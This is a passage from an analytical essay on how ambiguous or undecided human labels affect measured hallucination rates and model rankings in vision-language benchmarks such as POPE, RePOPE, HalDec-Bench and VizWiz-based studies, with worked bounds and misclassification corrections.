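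If a rater marks the last four words of "A woman walks past a fence with a bicycle behind it" as "unsure", the whole sentence becomes "inaccurate", even though the woman and the fence are in plain view. Another rater may be just as doubtful but leave those words unmarked. Gunjal and colleagues allowed raters to skip a few words in sentences with many parts, and counted unmarked words as "accurate" by default. The same doubt can therefore lead to opposite labels, depending on whether the rater marks it.

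In their human evaluation of the improved models, they changed the rule again, dividing the number of inaccurate words by the total number of words, excluding those labeled as analysis. Words that a rater marked "unsure" would then add to the total but not to the errors. So the doubtful bicycle, which counts against a sentence in the training labels, would slightly improve the score in the evaluation.

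There is a good argument for the strict rule when someone will rely on the description without seeing the picture. A blind person who asks what is behind the fence may be better served by a model that mentions only what the picture supports. Using the rule in training also discourages a model from naming objects in blurry parts of an image.

But a model can then lower its error rate by saying less. Gunjal and colleagues recognise the general problem, and give the example of a model that never hallucinates because it outputs nothing. On the street photo, the strict rule favours the cautious model even if there was a bicycle. When "unsure" and "inaccurate" share a label, readers also cannot tell how many of the recorded errors were inventions and how many were claims that raters could not check.

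The name of the merged label matters too. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of text-only models, raters compared claims with news articles. They had to supply evidence when they labeled a claim as refuted, and they had a separate label for claims with insufficient evidence either way. The researchers then merged both labels into "Not Fully Supported", which is true of both kinds of claim. Calling the doubtful bicycle "inaccurate", by contrast, asserts something that nobody has established.

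### Giving the model the benefit of the doubt

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has the opposite rule, although an automatic grader applies it rather than a person. The grader compares a model's caption with one that a person wrote and checks each difference against the image. A false claim counts as a hallucination, but a claim that can't be settled because the image is ambiguous does not, whether it contradicts the human caption or only adds to it. So if the human caption leaves out the bicycle and the grader can't make out the smear, a model that names the bicycle isn't penalized.

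The researchers describe this as conservative, and it is in the sense that it avoids counting doubtful cases against the model. Their count is a low estimate of how much unsupported content a caption contains. For someone who has to act on the caption, though, counting the bicycle as an error would be more cautious. Readers therefore still have to ask which mistake evaluators are trying to avoid when they call their treatment of doubt "conservative".

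### Asking someone else to decide

Many evaluators adjudicate doubtful cases instead of leaving them undecided. For *VIGIL* (2026), a dataset of mistakes in pictures that models produced from instructions, two people described the errors they found, and a third resolved the discrepancies and wrote the final labels. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a text-only test, pairs of native speakers discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

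In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, two raters judged statements about a sample of the photos, and a third settled their disagreements. Raters could mark a statement "Unsure" if the photo was blurred, its resolution was too low or something hid the object, but the instructions discouraged this label otherwise. If the evidence was simply absent, they had to answer "Incorrect".

The two raters agreed on correctness 77.5% of the time, so the third rater decided more than a fifth of the labels. Two raters who both chose "Unsure" would count as agreeing and would not need a third, and the researchers don't say what happens then. They report that images rarely lacked the necessary information, and cite near-perfect agreement on whether a question requires the image. This agreement is weak evidence for their claim, because everyone can agree that a question about the smear requires the photo even if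 the photo is too blurred to answer it.

Adjudication works well when the adjudicator has more evidence than the raters or a better grasp of the rules, because either is a good reason to overrule several people. In *VeriTrail*, the majority label became final for 81% of 560 claims. For the rest, the researchers used the label of one of the paper's authors, because the claim required more evidence than the raters had been given, the raters had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence, or no label had a majority.

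For the street photo, an adjudicator might have the original file at full resolution, or know that the category excludes toy bicycles. Discussion can help in the same way, because a rater who has spotted a handlebar can point it out for the others to check.

When there is no majority and nothing new to look at, an adjudicator only adds one more opinion. If two raters disagree about whether a smear is a bicycle and an adjudicator decides that it is, the label has the same support as a two-to-one vote but looks more authoritative. Consensus after discussion can also mislead, because a rater may have changed their answer after noticing the handlebars or only because they were tired of arguing.

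A single adjudicator can also push all the doubtful cases in one direction. In a large group of raters, Ana and Ben would balance each other. If Ana adjudicates alone, she applies her low threshold to every close case, which favours the bold model, whereas Ben would favour the cautious one. Adjudicating more cases doesn't solve this, since the same person decides them all.

Researchers who adjudicate for their own benchmark know its rules best, so they are a good choice for settling vague categories. But they may also have expectations about the results, and a smeared image contains little evidence that could show those expectations are wrong. Unless they keep the original votes, readers can't see where the researchers' judgement replaced the raters' or recalculate the scores without it.

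### Leaving "unsure" in the results

The remaining option is to report uncertain cases as uncertain. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), people judged whether a machine had labelled an image correctly. "Yes" confirmed the machine's label, "no" reversed it, and "unsure" was recorded as "unsure" in the ground truth. The researchers could then identify images on which even a fairly large group of people failed to reach a consensus. They needed these images because they wanted to recommend policies for dealing with ambiguity.

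*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports uncertainty in a separate column of a results table. Seven unpaid volunteers judged whether images supported claims from two sets of captions, one from the researchers' method and one from LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 model.

| Does the image support the claim? | Researchers' captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions |
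|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78.4% | 70.2% |
| Uncertain | 19.8% | 21.3% |
| No | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Not visual, or no answer | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Number of judgements | 111 | 47 |

The volunteers rejected no claims from the researchers' captions, but about one judgement in five was "uncertain", so the apparent error rate depends almost entirely on how one counts those judgements. Because they are reported in their own column, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. However, the samples are small, and the volunteers may have differed in how readily they chose "uncertain".

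Reporting undecided cases in a separate column makes it harder to rank models by a single number, which may be why evaluators often prefer to resolve them. Sometimes they don't explain how. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers produce labelled datasets, includes a code for publications in which researchers must have merged several labels per item but did not report how.

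Evaluators can report undecided cases in a separate "ambiguous" category, which lets readers choose how to count them. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did this in *DASH* when they checked the photos behind 137 answers by PaliGemma, a 2024 model, that POPE counts as hallucinations. They found the object in 35 cases (25.5%) and marked another 31 (22.6%) as ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear hallucinations. Counting the ambiguous cases as hallucinations too would raise the total to 102.

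## How far can undecided cases move a reported error rate?

Augustin and colleagues counted 31 of PaliGemma's 137 checked answers as ambiguous. Depending on how many of those were errors, the model hallucinated in 71 to 102 of the checked answers, or 52% to 74%, assuming the other 106 verdicts are correct.

The same reasoning works for any test. Suppose raters check n claims, judge e of them wrong and leave u undecided. Some unknown number x of the undecided claims are really wrong, and x can be anything from 0 to u. The true error rate is (e + x) ÷ n, so:

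e ÷ n ≤ true error rate ≤ (e + u) ÷ n

Counting undecided claims as correct gives the lower bound of the error rate, and counting them as errors gives the upper bound. The bounds differ by u ÷ n, the share of claims that raters left undecided. Dropping the undecided claims gives a rate of e ÷ (n − u), which for PaliGemma is 71 ÷ 106, or 67%.

Dropping the undecided claims gives the same error rate as assuming they are wrong exactly as often as the decided ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives equivalent bounds for surveys and medical studies with missing outcomes, and considers the assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

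When errors are rare, dropping undecided claims is almost the same as counting them all as correct, so it also favours the model more than it may seem to. The reported figure exceeds the lower bound by (u ÷ n) × e ÷ (n − u). If 5% of the decided claims are wrong, the figure is therefore only 5% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one.

Testing more claims shrinks the margin of error from sampling but doesn't bring the bounds closer together. If raters can't decide 8% of 1,000 claims, they probably won't be able to decide about 8% of 100,000 similar ones, so the bounds will stay about eight points apart. To narrow that gap, evaluators need better evidence about the undecided claims, such as sharper copies of the photos.

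The bounds also assume that each undecided claim is either right or wrong. This holds for the smear behind the fence, because a bicycle either stood there or didn't, but not for the teddy bear until someone decides whether toys count as bears. In the teddy bear's case, the bounds show how much the error rate depends on the missing rule. If an evaluator counts anything the image doesn't support as a hallucination, as Mickus and colleagues do, a claim that nobody could check from the image is an error. The upper bound is then the right figure, as long as the raters were undecided because of the image and not because they needed an expert.

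### An example with two models

Suppose raters check 1,000 claims from each of two models. Model A often names things in blurry parts of the picture, while model B mostly describes what is clearly visible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong | 120 | 150 |
| Undecided | 80 | 10 |
| Error rate if undecided claims count as correct | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Error rate if the evaluator drops them | 13.0% | 15.2% |
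| Error rate if they count as errors | 20.0% | 16.0% |

The raters' verdicts are the same in all three rows, but model A has the lower error rate if the evaluator drops the undecided claims or counts them as correct, and model B does if the evaluator counts them as errors.

Which model actually makes fewer errors depends almost entirely on A's 80 undecided claims. A is better if fewer than 30 of them are wrong, however many of B's ten are wrong, and B is better if more than 40 are. An evaluator who can get better copies of some photos should therefore start with those behind A's undecided claims.

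### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Manski recounts that in 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers, but that Cochran later played it down because the values it gave were too large to be useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such bounds "worst case bounds" because they rest on no assumptions about the missing data and so include every value the observed data allow.

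Wide bounds are still useful because they show how much a single reported figure depends on an assumption. An evaluator who wants a narrower range can add an assumption and state it. It might be reasonable, for instance, to assume that undecided claims are wrong at least as often as decided ones, because blurry patches are hard for models too. The lower bound then rises to the error rate found by dropping the undecided claims. In the example, A's range becomes 13.0% to 20.0% and B's becomes 15.2% to 16.0%, so it's still unclear which is better. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

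Agreement among other models can't settle the undecided claims on its own. Models often agree on images that divide people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares eight image classifiers with human labels on two collections, one of small everyday photos and one of facial expressions. Among the images on which people disagreed, the classifiers gave conflicting answers for only 21.6% of the everyday photos and 53.5% of the faces. Where the classifiers agreed, they may have picked up details that people missed, or they may all have learned the same tendencies from similar training data.

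The link between model and human uncertainty is also weak for sentences about pictures. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the uncertainty of 13 models with that of people judging whether an image supports a statement. The median correlation was 0.147, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. An evaluator who didn't record the undecided cases therefore can't expect to recover them by looking for claims a model is uncertain about.

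### What if raters decide, but get it wrong?

Raters also make mistakes in the verdicts they reach, which we have so far treated as correct. These mistakes can shift an error rate even when raters decide every case.

Let p be the true share of claims that are wrong. Two properties of the raters matter. Their sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that they mark as wrong. (This is a hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory, which also goes by the name of sensitivity.) Their specificity is the share of right claims that they accept. The recorded errors are the wrong claims that raters catch plus the right claims that they mark by mistake:

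observed error rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 50 are wrong, so its true error rate is 5%. On average, raters with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catch 45 of the 50 wrong claims and also reject 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. They therefore record 92.5 errors, an observed error rate of 9.25%, which is almost twice the true rate. More than half of the recorded errors are correct claims that the raters rejected. With the same raters, a model that made no errors would have an observed error rate of 5% on average.

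This happens because right claims far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. These raters would overstate any true error rate below one third and understate any above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the same reversal for automatic graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that.

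Rater mistakes also make models' error rates look closer together than they are. With the same raters, a model with a true error rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 13.5%. It makes twice as many errors as the 5% model but appears to make only about one and a half times as many.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (observed error rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

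In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 5%, which is the true rate.

The correction also reconciles the results of Ana and Ben, who would mark 35.5% and 64.5% of a model's bicycle claims as hallucinations because their thresholds differ. Ana catches 60% of the false claims and accepts 89% of the true ones, while Ben catches 89% and accepts 60%. Putting either rater's figures into the formula gives the correct rate of 50%.

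### What does the correction assume?

Ana's and Ben's reported error rates are easy to correct because their example gives the right answers. Evaluators usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a smaller set of claims they know to be true or false. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that these estimates must carry over to the main study. If an evaluator validates raters on sharp photos and then has them judge blurred ones, the estimates will probably be too high. Sensitivity and specificity might also change with how common errors are, if the low-prevalence effect makes raters more reluctant to mark mistakes when mistakes are rare.

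An evaluator comparing models can use one pair of rates for all of them only if raters are equally good at judging each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states this condition for automatic graders, and it applies to people too. Raters may easily notice when an older model calls a dog a cat but miss a newer model's mistake about which way the dog is facing. The evaluator would then need a separate validation sample for each model.

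The correction also fails if raters do no better than chance. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result.

Even with good raters, the result depends heavily on specificity when errors are rare. Suppose the evaluator observes 9.25% and puts sensitivity at 90%:

| Specificity the evaluator assumes | Corrected error rate |
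|---|---|
| 97% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 5.0% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 90% | −0.9% |

A negative error rate is impossible, so the specificity assumed in the last row doesn't fit the observed rate. Changing the sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 95%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 5.0% to 5.7%.

Edwards and colleagues use real data to show the difficulty. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

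Another 19 participants refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested people who resembled those who refused in age, education, drinking and whether they exchanged sex for money. This changed the corrected figure only slightly, to 2.5%. But if nothing is known about those who refused, the share of participants who would test positive could be anywhere from 4.9% to 12.7%, even before correcting for the test's mistakes. Evaluators face the same two problems, missing results and measurement error, when some claims are undecided and raters make mistakes.

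*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue, as judged by an automatic grader. For a film catalogue, the researchers had only three human labels from which to estimate the grader's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main results.

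Unclear images pose a more basic problem because Lee and colleagues treat the labels in the validation sample as the truth. They assume that people agree on those labels or resolve disagreements through an agreed procedure. If nobody can tell what a smear in an image is, nobody can say whether a rater judged it correctly. An evaluator who leaves such cases out of the validation sample learns only how accurate raters are on images that can be decided.

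### Is 97% accuracy good enough?

Saito and colleagues checked 539 of their *HalDec-Bench* labels and found that 97% were accurate. That is less reassuring for GPT-5, whose recorded error rate was 6.5%, or about 145 of 2,228 sentences. If 3% of the 2,228 labels are also wrong, that is about 67 wrong labels, almost half the number of recorded errors.

The effect on the 6.5% error rate depends on which labels are wrong. If all 67 are correct sentences that someone marked "incorrect", the true rate is about 3.5%. If all 67 are hallucinations that everyone missed, it is about 9.5%.

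Less extreme assumptions also give very different answers, even when they fit the same overall labelling accuracy of 97%. Suppose the labelling process correctly labels 97% of right sentences and 97% of wrong ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives a true error rate of 3.7%. If instead 97% of the sentences labelled "correct" are correct and 97% of those labelled "incorrect" are incorrect, the true rate would be about 9.1%, because 3% of the many sentences labelled "correct" would be missed hallucinations.

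Saito and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong labels were of each kind or belonged to each model. The raters may have missed some hallucinations, because the special review covered sentences that at least one rater had marked "incorrect", so a mistake that every rater overlooked would not have triggered it. GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than those of older models, in which case the 3% would be too low for its sentences.

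Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the automatic grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they moved the overall rate by only four percentage points. A grader's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how close its reported error rate is to the true one, so evaluators need to report the two kinds of mistake separately.

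ShareGPT's captioner had an error rate of 26.6%, about 20 points above GPT-5's, and the 3% rate of wrong labels found in the audit couldn't close that gap. But GPT-4o's error rate was 8.2%, only 1.7 points above GPT-5's. Label errors could easily create or hide a gap of that size if they affected the two models differently.

The 6.5% also leaves out an unpublished number of "unknown" sentences. The upper bound on GPT-5's error rate would be 7.4% if raters couldn't decide 1% of its sentences, and about 16% if they couldn't decide 10%.

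### What happens when evaluators remove unclear photos first?

Evaluators can also lose undecided cases before they test any model, by keeping only photos that they can judge. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) document this unusually well in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They tested how well vision-language models identify products in photos taken by blind people.

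The study began with a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI tools to describe images. About two thirds said they would mostly or always use AI without human help to read a food label. More than half said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One participant recalled a tool mistaking canned pears for canned peaches, which her husband was severely allergic to. Participants also complained of descriptions that were true but too vague, such as "beans" without the type.

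Garg and colleagues therefore required three details for each product: what it was, its brand and its variety. They took their photos from the VizWiz collection and narrowed them down in several steps:

1. They started with 23,431 photos and kept those that contained text and that no more than two of five crowd workers had called unrecognisable. This left 14,398.
2. They formed a clear set of 2,599 photos in which at least four workers had found no flaws, and a poor set of 5,432 in which at least four had reported the same flaw, such as blur or bad framing.
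3. Four researchers looked through both sets and removed photos without products, photos with several products, and kinds of object that are hard to verify, such as clothing and books. They also removed clear photos with even mild distortions. This left 729 clear and 1,696 poor photos.
4. They wrote down the product, brand and variety for each photo, searching online when unsure. A second researcher checked every answer. If they remained uncertain or couldn't agree, they removed the photo.

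After the last step, the clear set still had 729 photos, but the poor set had shrunk by a third, from 1,696 to 1,130. The final collection had 1,859 photos.

The researchers then asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to describe every photo. They graded all 7,436 captions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. A caption had to give all three details correctly and contain no major invention. On a shared trial of 200 captions, the four graders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, far higher than the 0.41 that Mickus and colleagues found for ordinary model answers. The graders had a verified answer for each photo, which probably made agreement much easier.

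The last column of the table shows the range of accuracy each model could have had on all 1,696 poor photos. The lower figure assumes the model would have been wrong about every missing photo, and the higher figure assumes it would have been right about all of them.

| | 729 clear photos | 1,130 poor photos | Bounds for all 1,696 poor photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 49.9% to 83.3% |
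| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 47.8% to 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 29.4% to 62.7% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% to 57.4% |

GPT-4.1, for example, described 846 of the 1,130 poor photos correctly. If the 566 missing photos are included, it could have described anywhere from 846 to 1,412 of 1,696 correctly. Among the photos the researchers kept, its accuracy was 23.6 percentage points lower on poor photos than on clear ones. For the larger set, the difference could be anywhere from 15 to 49 points.

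These bounds are only illustrative, because some photos may be missing for reasons other than being too unclear to judge. Some showed only a barcode, which can be sharp and still not tell a person what the product is. The researchers also moved 17 photos from the poor set to the clear one because workers had wrongly reported them as rotated. It is unclear whether the figure of 1,696 still included these.

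The missing photos, though, seem to be the ones people found hardest. The initial filter allowed up to two "unrecognisable" votes, yet no photo in the final poor set has more than one. The models also did worse on photos with more flaws. GPT-4.1 was right about 82.8% of the poor photos with one flaw, 69.4% of those with several, and 57.3% of those whose flaws were blur and rotation. If it had also been right about 57.3% of the missing photos, its accuracy on all 1,696 would have been 69%. It might have done even worse on the missing photos, since people had been able to identify the products in the photos that remained.

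Garg and colleagues had a good reason to leave out unclear photos. When discussing the kinds of object they excluded, they say such cases are realistic and worth identifying, but they needed answers they could verify to study how models fail. Without a known answer, they couldn't have separated a model's failure to read a blurry label from their own. Their results show that blur, bad framing and rotation reduce accuracy even when a sighted person can still identify the product.

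The 74.9% is therefore GPT-4.1's accuracy on poor photos of products that sighted researchers could identify, sometimes with the help of a web search. A blind person can't tell from it how often the model will be right about poor photos in general. For some products, the two rates could be far apart. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Nathan Davis, Bo Xie and Danna Gurari, who found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible. The grading also leaves out expiry dates and ingredient lists. Survey participants wanted this information, but the researchers couldn't label it reliably from the photos.

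The study also doesn't show what models do when a photo doesn't contain the answer. One blurred photo that stayed in the collection shows the pink lid of a Yoplait yoghurt. Gemini described it as a Godiva chocolate, Llama as a can of Dr Pepper and Molmo as a bag of coffee. GPT-4.1 called it an aluminium can but added that the brand couldn't be identified. All four captions counted as wrong because the researchers had worked out that it was yoghurt. If they hadn't, they would have removed the photo, and none of the captions would have counted as errors.

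## Can ambiguous labels change which model looks best?

In the invented comparison of models A and B, which model ranked higher depended on how the evaluator counted 90 undecided claims. That choice is often hard to see in real tests, because every question has a definite label and the score looks like a plain count of right answers. Some of those labels are wrong, and others mark one answer as correct where careful people would disagree.

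A bad label affects the gap between two models only if they answer the question differently. When a bold model answers "yes" and a cautious one answers "no", correcting a wrong label moves the gap by two points, and removing the question moves it by one.

Over a whole test, these shifts can add up or cancel out. If most of the bad labels are "yes", they favour models that answer "yes" readily and can put the wrong model first. If they favour neither model, they mainly narrow the score gap between strong and weak models.

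### What happened when two people relabelled POPE?

Many researchers use POPE, the yes/no test built on COCO labels, to rank models, so it is a good place to look for a reversal. To create RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 of POPE's images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
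| "No", random objects | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular objects | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial objects | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all three sets | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the "yes" labels were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 6% of the "no" labels. Most of the wrong "yes" labels were for objects similar or related to what was in the photo, such as a motorcycle for a scooter, broccoli for parsley, or a laptop for a mouse and keyboard. The wrong "no" labels mostly came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw.

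Most of the ambiguous cases that Neuhaus and Hein show are problems of definition. COCO's workers were inconsistent about whether to count a teddy bear as a bear, a motorcycle as a bicycle, or an airport vehicle as a car. The published percentages don't separate these cases from objects that are too small or blurred to identify.

Neuhaus and Hein reversed the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open-weight models from 2024–25 on the original and revised versions. The table shows six of them, with F1 averaged over the three sets of questions.

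| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% (2nd) | 94.1% (3rd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8% | 89.4% (5th) | 90.6% (15th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

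The ranks make the change look bigger than it is, because only 1.4 points originally separated first place from twelfth. But with the new labels, InternVL2.5-78B scores 2.8 points higher than InternVL2.5-26B, so the reversal is not just a reordering of nearly tied models.

### Why had cautious models scored worse?

On the original labels, InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 of 1,500 objects, while InternVL2.5-26B missed 98. On the new labels, the larger model misses about 78 and the smaller one about 12. So at least 176 of the larger model's original misses were on questions whose "yes" label was wrong or ambiguous. POPE had counted a miss when the model said "no" to things like a scooter labelled as a motorcycle.

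The new labels also removed most of the smaller model's recorded misses, but it had few to begin with. Its weakness is false positives, and the new labels hardly changed their number (about 217 before and 215 after, on average). The larger model has only about 60 false positives.

All 17 models follow this pattern. The six that said "yes" least often on POPE all moved up, and the five that said "yes" most often all moved down. Saying "yes" readily had helped models on POPE, because "yes" usually matched the label when an object was doubtful.

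The new labels also reduced the share of questions whose answer is "yes" from half to about 43%, which Neuhaus and Hein warn could bias accuracy. This affects F1 too, because more "no" questions give a model that tends to answer "yes" more chances to produce false positives. To check whether this explains the reversal, one can average the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions, which gives both equal weight. By this measure, the two InternVL models were level on POPE, at 89.5% for the smaller and 89.4% for the larger. On RePOPE the larger model leads by 94.7% to 92.6%, so its lead does not depend on the balance of the questions.

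### Was it the corrections or the removals?

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions in one step, and they don't report the effect of each change separately. Their counts can still be used to partly separate the two effects, because relabelling a question doesn't change a model's answer to it. If a model's total number of "yes" answers falls, the missing ones must have been answers to the removed questions.

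On the random set, the relabelling removed 226 questions that people couldn't settle. InternVL2.5-78B's total of "yes" answers fell from 1,258 to 1,123, so it had said "yes" to 135 of the removed questions, or 60%. InternVL2.5-26B's total fell from 1,462 to 1,261, so it had said "yes" to 201 of them, or 89%.

Of those 226 questions, 207 were originally labeled "yes" and 19 "no". The counts don't show how each model's "yes" answers were divided between the two groups, so the scores for a single step are ranges.

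| F1 on the random set | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-78B |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Only remove ambiguous questions | 94.0% to 95.5% | 92.0% to 93.0% |
| Only correct wrong labels | 94.2% to 95.5% | 92.5% to 93.4% |
| Both | 95.0% | 95.5% |

On this set, removing the ambiguous questions would have cut the smaller model's lead from 4.3 points to between 1.1 and 3.6, and correcting the wrong labels would have had a similar effect, so neither step alone would have reversed the order. Averaged over all three sets, where the original lead was only 1.4 points, either step would have left the two models less than two points apart, and the ranges overlap too much to tell which would have been ahead. Ambiguity contributed to the reversal, but the clear change of order on RePOPE also required the corrections.

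### Can the new labels be trusted?

Two people can make mistakes too, and they have their own thresholds, as Ana and Ben did when they judged blurred photos. If both of Neuhaus and Hein's labellers were strict about what counts as a motorcycle or a dining table, they would have reversed or removed "yes" labels that a more lenient pair would have kept. Cautious models would then have gained from this strictness as well as from the correction of real errors. Because the labels record only a consensus, nobody can tell from them how often the two disagreed at first or which of them gave way.

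A separate audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) provides a partial check. From POPE's 9,000 questions, it picked out 340 on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, answered each question from its image without seeing the label, and contradicted 296 of the 340 labels. A person checked 15 POPE questions and confirmed all eight label errors that the model had flagged among them.

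To estimate how many other labels were wrong, Mohammad and Younis had the same model judge a random sample of questions from POPE and similar tests. It found five wrong labels among the 92 questions it could decide. Applying this rate to the unaudited questions brings the estimated share of wrong labels in POPE to 8.5%, which they describe as in line with RePOPE.

The new estimate matches RePOPE's only loosely. RePOPE found errors in about 5.5% of POPE's questions, or 14.5% if ambiguous ones count too. Around 60% of the errors in the new estimate are extrapolated from those five labels, and a sample that small is consistent with a total anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The audit also mainly covered questions where nearly all the models rejected the label. These questions can't do much to change the models' ranking, because nearly every model gives the same answer. The audit therefore supports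 the finding that POPE has many bad labels, but it provides little evidence about the ones that separated bold models from cautious ones.

Bad labels matter more when models make few mistakes. On the random set, InternVL2.5-78B originally had 12 false positives, while 24 of the 1,500 "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues responded by building a harder test, DASH-B, from web images that had led several models to report absent objects. Two people confirmed that each object was absent, and one person checked that the matching "yes" images clearly contained it. These checks should make the labels more reliable, but only for images that people find clear.

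### Do corrected labels usually change the order?

Ambiguous labels often don't change which model looks best. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet, a program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels as suspicious, and five workers then looked at each flagged image. The 2,916 labels that fewer than three workers accepted were counted as errors. Correcting or removing the errors did not change the ranking of the classifiers on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photos.

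But larger classifiers reproduced the systematic errors in the labels more often than smaller ones, so they did worse on the mislabelled images once people had corrected the labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small classifier, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in the test. The comparison also leaves out many unclear images, which Northcutt and colleagues removed because they had no single correct answer to score against. The workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels. For the rest, they saw both of the suggested categories, saw neither, or couldn't agree.

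ImageNet-Hard, a more recent test, has far worse labels but still ranks models in a fairly stable order. It consists of images that an earlier classifier got wrong no matter how they were cropped. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the labels on the half that comes from ImageNet with a complete relabelling by people. For 32% of those images, every answer the test accepts was wrong.

The main reason is how the images were selected. A classifier can be marked wrong because the image is difficult or because its label is wrong, so selecting failures collects both kinds of image. Guo showed this with 66 classifiers on the ordinary ImageNet photos. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the photos that every classifier got wrong. Only 11% of those photos had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and contained nothing that any classifier named correctly.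 A test that keeps only the questions models fail can therefore end up with mostly wrong labels.

Guo then rescored 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half in two ways. Adding the relabellers' answers to those already accepted raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the relabellers' answers, and excluding images in which they had found no ImageNet category, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the classifier gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where its wrong answer had matched a wrong label. Classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two places. A third of the labels could be wrong without much effect on the ranking because the errors lowered the leading classifiers' scores by similar amounts.

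More complete labels changed which object detector ranked first on one dataset but not on another. Penquitt and colleagues scored six of these programs, which draw a box around each object they find, on the original labels and on their own more complete ones. On COCO, the best and worst detectors kept their places and two neighbouring pairs swapped. On KITTI, the collection of street scenes, Grounding DINO, which can look for any object that a user names, moved from fourth place to first. Its score rose from 29.2 to 39.4, while RT-DETR's fell from 78.5 to 27.3.

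Penquitt and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on KITTI had learned which objects its labellers tended to mark. Grounding DINO probably reported many real objects that the old labels left out, and lost points for them. Many of these objects were in areas that KITTI's creators had told evaluators to ignore, so the reversal comes from both labelling mistakes and a different rule about what to count. Doubtful objects can't explain the reversal, because this comparison used only labels with at least 80% support.

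A similar bias affected detectors that trace an object's outline. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) redrew COCO's rough outlines and tested fifty detectors. Detectors that produced sharper outlines scored higher on the new labels, which means the old labels had penalised them for precision.

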